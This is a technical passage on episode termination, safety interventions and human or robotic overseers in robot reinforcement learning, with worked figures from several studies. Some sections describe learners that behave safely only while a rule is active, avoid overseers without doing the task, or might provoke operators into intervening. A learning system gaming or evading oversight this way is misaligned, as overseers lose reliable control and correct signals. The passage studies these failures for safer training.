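These recommendations for impact and torque are inferences from the kind of damage and the arithmetic of the rules. None of these projects compared immediate and delayed termination for either condition. The bicycle's rule ends the episode immediately for both once the conditions are active, which is consistent with the recommendations but doesn't test them.

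Impact and torque conditions can still start late in training if all training is in simulation, because no hardware can break there. They must stay active long enough for the policy to change its movements before it runs on a real robot. The final policy should also pass a test with every hardware limit in force, since it may have learned its basic movement with some limits off.

An immediate impact condition can conflict with a recovery window. If hitting the floor ends the episode, a robot that falls from standing never practises getting up. A designer could set the impact limit high enough to allow a controlled fall, so that the episode continues only if the robot lands softly. Some episodes could also start on the floor, as in Lei and colleagues' training, so that the policy can learn to get up before it has learned to fall well.

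## Termination when the robot itself is learning

If training runs on a physical robot, limits on impact and torque must apply from the start, because the hardware can break in the first episode and the learner receives no signal about damage until it has happened. A simulated robot can cross a harmful limit thousands of times while the learner finds out that this lowers the return. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) acknowledge in *Leave no Trace* that their method can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until the robot has visited that state or a similar one.

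Each termination may also require a person to reset the robot, and data collection stops until then. If a robot falls every 10 seconds and someone takes 30 seconds to stand it up again, it practises for only a quarter of the time and falls 90 times an hour. Wear accumulates across episodes because resetting the robot's pose does not repair its gears. A gear that survives 1,000 such falls would last about 11 hours. Even collecting data on real robots for *ASAP* damaged two G1 humanoids to some extent.

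### Ending the attempt before the damage

A rule that protects a real robot must fire while there is still time to prevent damage. Suppose a robot breaks if it tilts past 60 degrees, and its backup controller needs 0.2 seconds to stop a fall. If the robot tilts at 100 degrees per second during that time, it moves another 20 degrees, so the rule must fire at 40 degrees or earlier. A simulated robot could practise between 40 and 60 degrees and learn to recover from some of those states, but the rule prevents the real robot from practising there.

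Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, calculate how much return such a margin can cost. In their method, a backup policy takes over whenever the rule blocks an action, and the learner receives a penalty of 1. Ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1. If training finds the best policy under these conditions, its return falls short of any other policy's by at most

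(1 + 1/(1 − γ)) × P

where P is the discounted probability that the other policy would trigger the rule. With γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. If the best unrestricted policy would trigger the rule with a probability of 0.05, the loss is at most about 5. If a wider margin raises that probability to 0.5, the loss could reach about 50. A margin that the best policy would never enter costs nothing in final performance.

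### Learning to get back

Eysenbach and colleagues train two policies together, one to attempt the task and one to return the robot to its starting state. Before the robot takes an action, the program checks the reset policy's value estimate for that action. If the estimate is below a threshold, the robot doesn't take the action, and the reset policy takes over.

If the reward is 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, the estimate is roughly the probability that the robot can get back. A threshold of 0.4 then ends the attempt when the next action would leave less than a 40 per cent chance of getting back. As the reset policy improves, it can bring the robot back from more states, and the task policy may explore further. A person resets the robot only after the reset policy has failed a set number of times in a row.

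The estimates are least reliable in unfamiliar states, so the program normally trains 20 value networks and ends the attempt if any estimate falls below the threshold. With a single network, a simulated arm failed to learn to push a puck to a target and still needed many manual resets.

With the full method, the arm needed half as many manual resets as with ordinary training to reach the same final reward, but it learned somewhat more slowly. A simulated two-legged runner on a cliff needed about a tenth as many resets and ended with a higher reward. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that the ordinary learner wasted practice time in states it couldn't leave. These figures slightly overstate the method's performance because they are medians over only the random seeds that solved the task.

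More caution did not always reduce performance. For the arm, raising the threshold to 80, out of a maximum of 100, cut manual resets by a third with almost no loss of reward. Allowing the arm four reset attempts instead of one cut manual resets by a further factor of 2.5, but reduced the reward by up to a quarter. In a small grid task, learners that cautiously combined the networks' estimates failed to explore when the threshold was high.

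All these experiments ran in simulation, so they provide no evidence about wear. The method also treats a state as safe if the robot can return from it, which is a poor test for hardware damage. A robot that cracks a gear in a hard landing but stands up again has still reset successfully. Eysenbach and colleagues note a related limitation in that their method counts every manual reset as equally bad, whether the robot has pushed a block out of reach or broken a wine glass.

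### Taking over and handing back control

An episode can continue after a recovery policy takes control from the learner. *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022) describes how Google trained a real four-legged robot this way. The recovery policy takes over when the robot enters a "safety trigger set", for example when its body is too low and tilts too far. An approximate model of the robot then predicts its future states, and the learner gets control back once all of them are safe.

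The team chose the initial trigger set so that the feet stayed in positions from which the recovery policy could save the robot. They then adjusted the set on the real robot while it ran a random policy. During training, the learner received a penalty for each takeover, and its observation included a warning when the robot was approaching the trigger set.

The robot learned an energy-saving gait and a narrow "catwalk" gait without falls or manual resets. Use of the recovery policy dropped from 20 per cent to nearly zero for the energy-saving gait. Balancing on two diagonal legs was much harder, and the robot fell four times even though its policy had already trained in simulation. The final policy could balance through up to four jumps, compared with one before the real-world training, but use of the recovery policy dropped only from 82.5 to 67.5 per cent. Yang's post reports the number of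 falls but not wear or the loads on the joints during recoveries.

A robot can also learn an unsafe policy while staying safe throughout training. Wagener and colleagues trained a simulated HalfCheetah to keep one part of its body within a height range. One version of their rule predicted the height after the next action and intervened slightly before the limit. The robot never left that range during training, but it consistently did once the rule was switched off.

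According to Wagener and colleagues, the likely cause is that the robot could reach states where the rule blocked every available action. The penalty then comes too late to teach the policy a better action, and the reward collected before reaching such a state can outweigh it. A version of the rule that planned several steps ahead intervened while a safe action remained, and policies trained with it were consistently safe when run without it. The margin therefore has to leave enough time for the learner to choose a different action, as well as for the backup to work.

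Their rule also avoids pointless interventions. It intervenes only if the proposed action would raise the estimated chance of failure by more than a threshold η, compared with letting the backup policy act immediately. With η at 0.05, the rule intervenes if the action would raise that chance from 2 to 10 per cent. If the robot is already falling and the action would raise it from 90 to 92 per cent, the learner keeps control, because the backup would hardly help. A rule that blocks every high-risk action would intervene in both cases.

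### When a person ends the attempt

A person watching a robot may put up with one stumble and press the stop button after the fourth. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, model this with a hidden cost for each action. The chance that the observer ends the episode on a given step is

1/(1 + e^(b − C))

where C is the total cost so far and b sets the observer's patience. With b = 5 and a cost of 1 per stumble, the chance is 0.7 per cent per step before any stumble, 12 per cent after three and 50 per cent after five. The step on which the person presses the button may be harmless, so a learner that blames only that step draws the wrong conclusion.

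The method estimates the hidden costs from both the steps that ended an episode and those that didn't. It includes the running total of these costs in the policy's observation and scales future reward by the estimated chance of continuing. This is a form of graded termination in which the program learns δ from the observer instead of calculating it from known limits.

Tennenholtz and colleagues tested the method in a driving game. Five people watched recorded driving and marked 512 points at which they would have stopped the car because of "continual discomfort". A model trained on these examples then replaced the human observers. Over five runs, the method scored 8.3 on average, compared with 4.9 for a standard learner and 7.4 for one that received a fixed penalty at each termination. The spread between runs was about 1.5, so the gap between 7.4 and 8.3 is weak evidence. Without scaling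 future reward, the method scored only 5.9.

A robot can learn to avoid being stopped without learning to do its task. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, trained a simulated lunar lander with an overseer that stopped it when it descended too fast near the ground. An earlier method, RLIF, which learns only to avoid interventions, kept the lander away from the ground altogether. This timid policy comes from the overseer's choices rather than from a fixed limit. Pronovost and colleagues' method, RIFT, also keeps the policy close to an earlier one that already encodes some knowledge of landing, and with it the lander learned to land.

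RIFT also performed better than RLIF when the stop came late. With a delay of 32 steps, RIFT's success rate stayed at 99 per cent, while RLIF's fell from 62 to 1 per cent. On a robot that takes 50 steps a second, that delay is 0.64 seconds, a plausible reaction time for a person.

Needless stops hurt learning more than missed stops. RIFT still succeeded 95 per cent of the time when the overseer missed 99 per cent of the steps where it should have stopped the robot. But when a successful run had a 99 per cent chance of a needless stop, success fell to 61 per cent, because the learner rarely reached the later part of the task. A person guarding an expensive robot still has good reason to prefer needless stops to missed ones. The overseers in these tests were programs, so the tests didn't measure how often real people make either mistake.

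### How to record an intervention

Suppose a robot earns 1 per step with γ = 0.99, and the learner values standing at 100. The robot lurches into a state that the learner values at 60, and an operator catches it and stands it upright. The learning target for the lurch depends on how the program records the catch:

| Record | Learning target for the lurch |
|---|---|
| Termination | 1 |
| Truncation | 1 + 0.99 × 60 = 60.4 |
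| Truncation with a penalty of 20 | 40.4 |
| Ordinary step that ends upright | 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100 |

In the last row, the policy gets credit for the operator's success. The learner assigns lurching as high a value as standing, so the robot will lurch again when nobody is there to catch it. If the catch takes several steps, the error builds up more slowly, because the value of each state in the rescue rises towards the value of the next state.

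Wagener and colleagues record an intervention as a termination. They keep the policy's proposed action, give it a reward of −1, and leave the backup policy's actions out of the data. This suits an intervention that prevented a crash, since the robot would have earned no more reward after crashing. It also relies on the task rewards never being negative, since a robot that loses reward on every step might learn to provoke the operator into intervening.

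Pronovost and colleagues use truncation with a penalty of 1 so that the learner weighs interventions against the earlier policy's knowledge of the task. They also tested recording stops as terminations with zero penalty. The loss of future value alone then outweighed everything else, so the policy still learned to avoid interventions and its success rate collapsed.

Truncation without a penalty relies on the learner's own estimate of the lurch's value, so it does little to discourage lurching if that estimate is too high, such as the mistaken 95. Kobayashi's hanging robot had the same problem with its current limit.

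How an intervention is recorded should therefore depend on the reason for it. A catch that prevented a crash is close to a termination. If the operator paused a healthy robot to change its battery, the episode should be truncated without a penalty. If the operator disliked a movement that wasn't dangerous, a penalty can be set according to how much the movement matters. A single stop button doesn't distinguish these cases, so the operator would have to log the reason.

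Pronovost and colleagues note that the learner can still use the rescuer's actions by adding them to its data as examples of steps without an intervention. This works for algorithms that learn the value of each action separately, provided the program stores the action the robot actually carried out. PPO is designed for data from its own policy, so the learner can't simply add the rescuer's actions. If the operator holds the robot up by hand, the robot's actions don't explain the result, so those steps are best left out.

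Pronovost and colleagues point out that learning only from the rescuer's actions makes no use of the information in the decision to intervene, so the robot may learn to correct mistakes without learning to avoid them.

### A robot arm as overseer

More recent work automates both the rescue and the reset. In *Robot Trains Robot*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) hung ToddlerBot, a humanoid 56 centimetres tall and weighing 3.4 kilograms, from a robot arm by four elastic ropes. For walking, the humanoid stands on a treadmill while the arm follows its horizontal movements and helps hold it upright. An episode ends when the trunk pitches past a threshold or a sensor on the arm measures a large horizontal force. The arm then lifts the robot back into position without human help.

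The ropes also affect the data. While they carry part of the robot's weight, a step can succeed because of the arm, and the policy gets the credit, as it can for a rescuer's success. Hu and colleagues reduce the help gradually by lowering the arm 2 centimetres over 50,000 time steps, until it provides almost no support. A real robot gets much less practice than simulated robots do. HoloMotion-1's 8,192 simulated robots would collect 50,000 time steps in about an eighth of a second of simulated time.

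The walking policy had already trained in simulation. On the real robot, Hu and colleagues kept its network fixed and adjusted only a small set of numbers that describe the robot's physical behaviour to the policy. This probably also limits how wildly the robot can move. Twenty minutes of real-world training roughly doubled its walking speed. In a second task, the robot learned to swing on the ropes from scratch within 15 minutes.

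Hu and colleagues chose ToddlerBot partly because it can train unattended without damaging itself, and its motors can run for over an hour without overheating. They argue that the approach should extend to full-size humanoids, since industrial arms can lift up to 600 kilograms. Such an arm could carry a full-size humanoid, but the heavier robot's joints would take much larger forces when it stumbled or when the ropes caught it.

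If falls did less damage, the termination rule could fire later and leave the robot more states to practise in. In *SafeFall*, a protective policy reduced peak contact forces by 68.3 per cent and joint torques by 78.4 per cent compared with unprotected falls. The paper's fall predictor had a false-alarm rate of only 0.06 per cent, but it may do worse with a policy early in training, whose ordinary movements can look much like the start of a fall.
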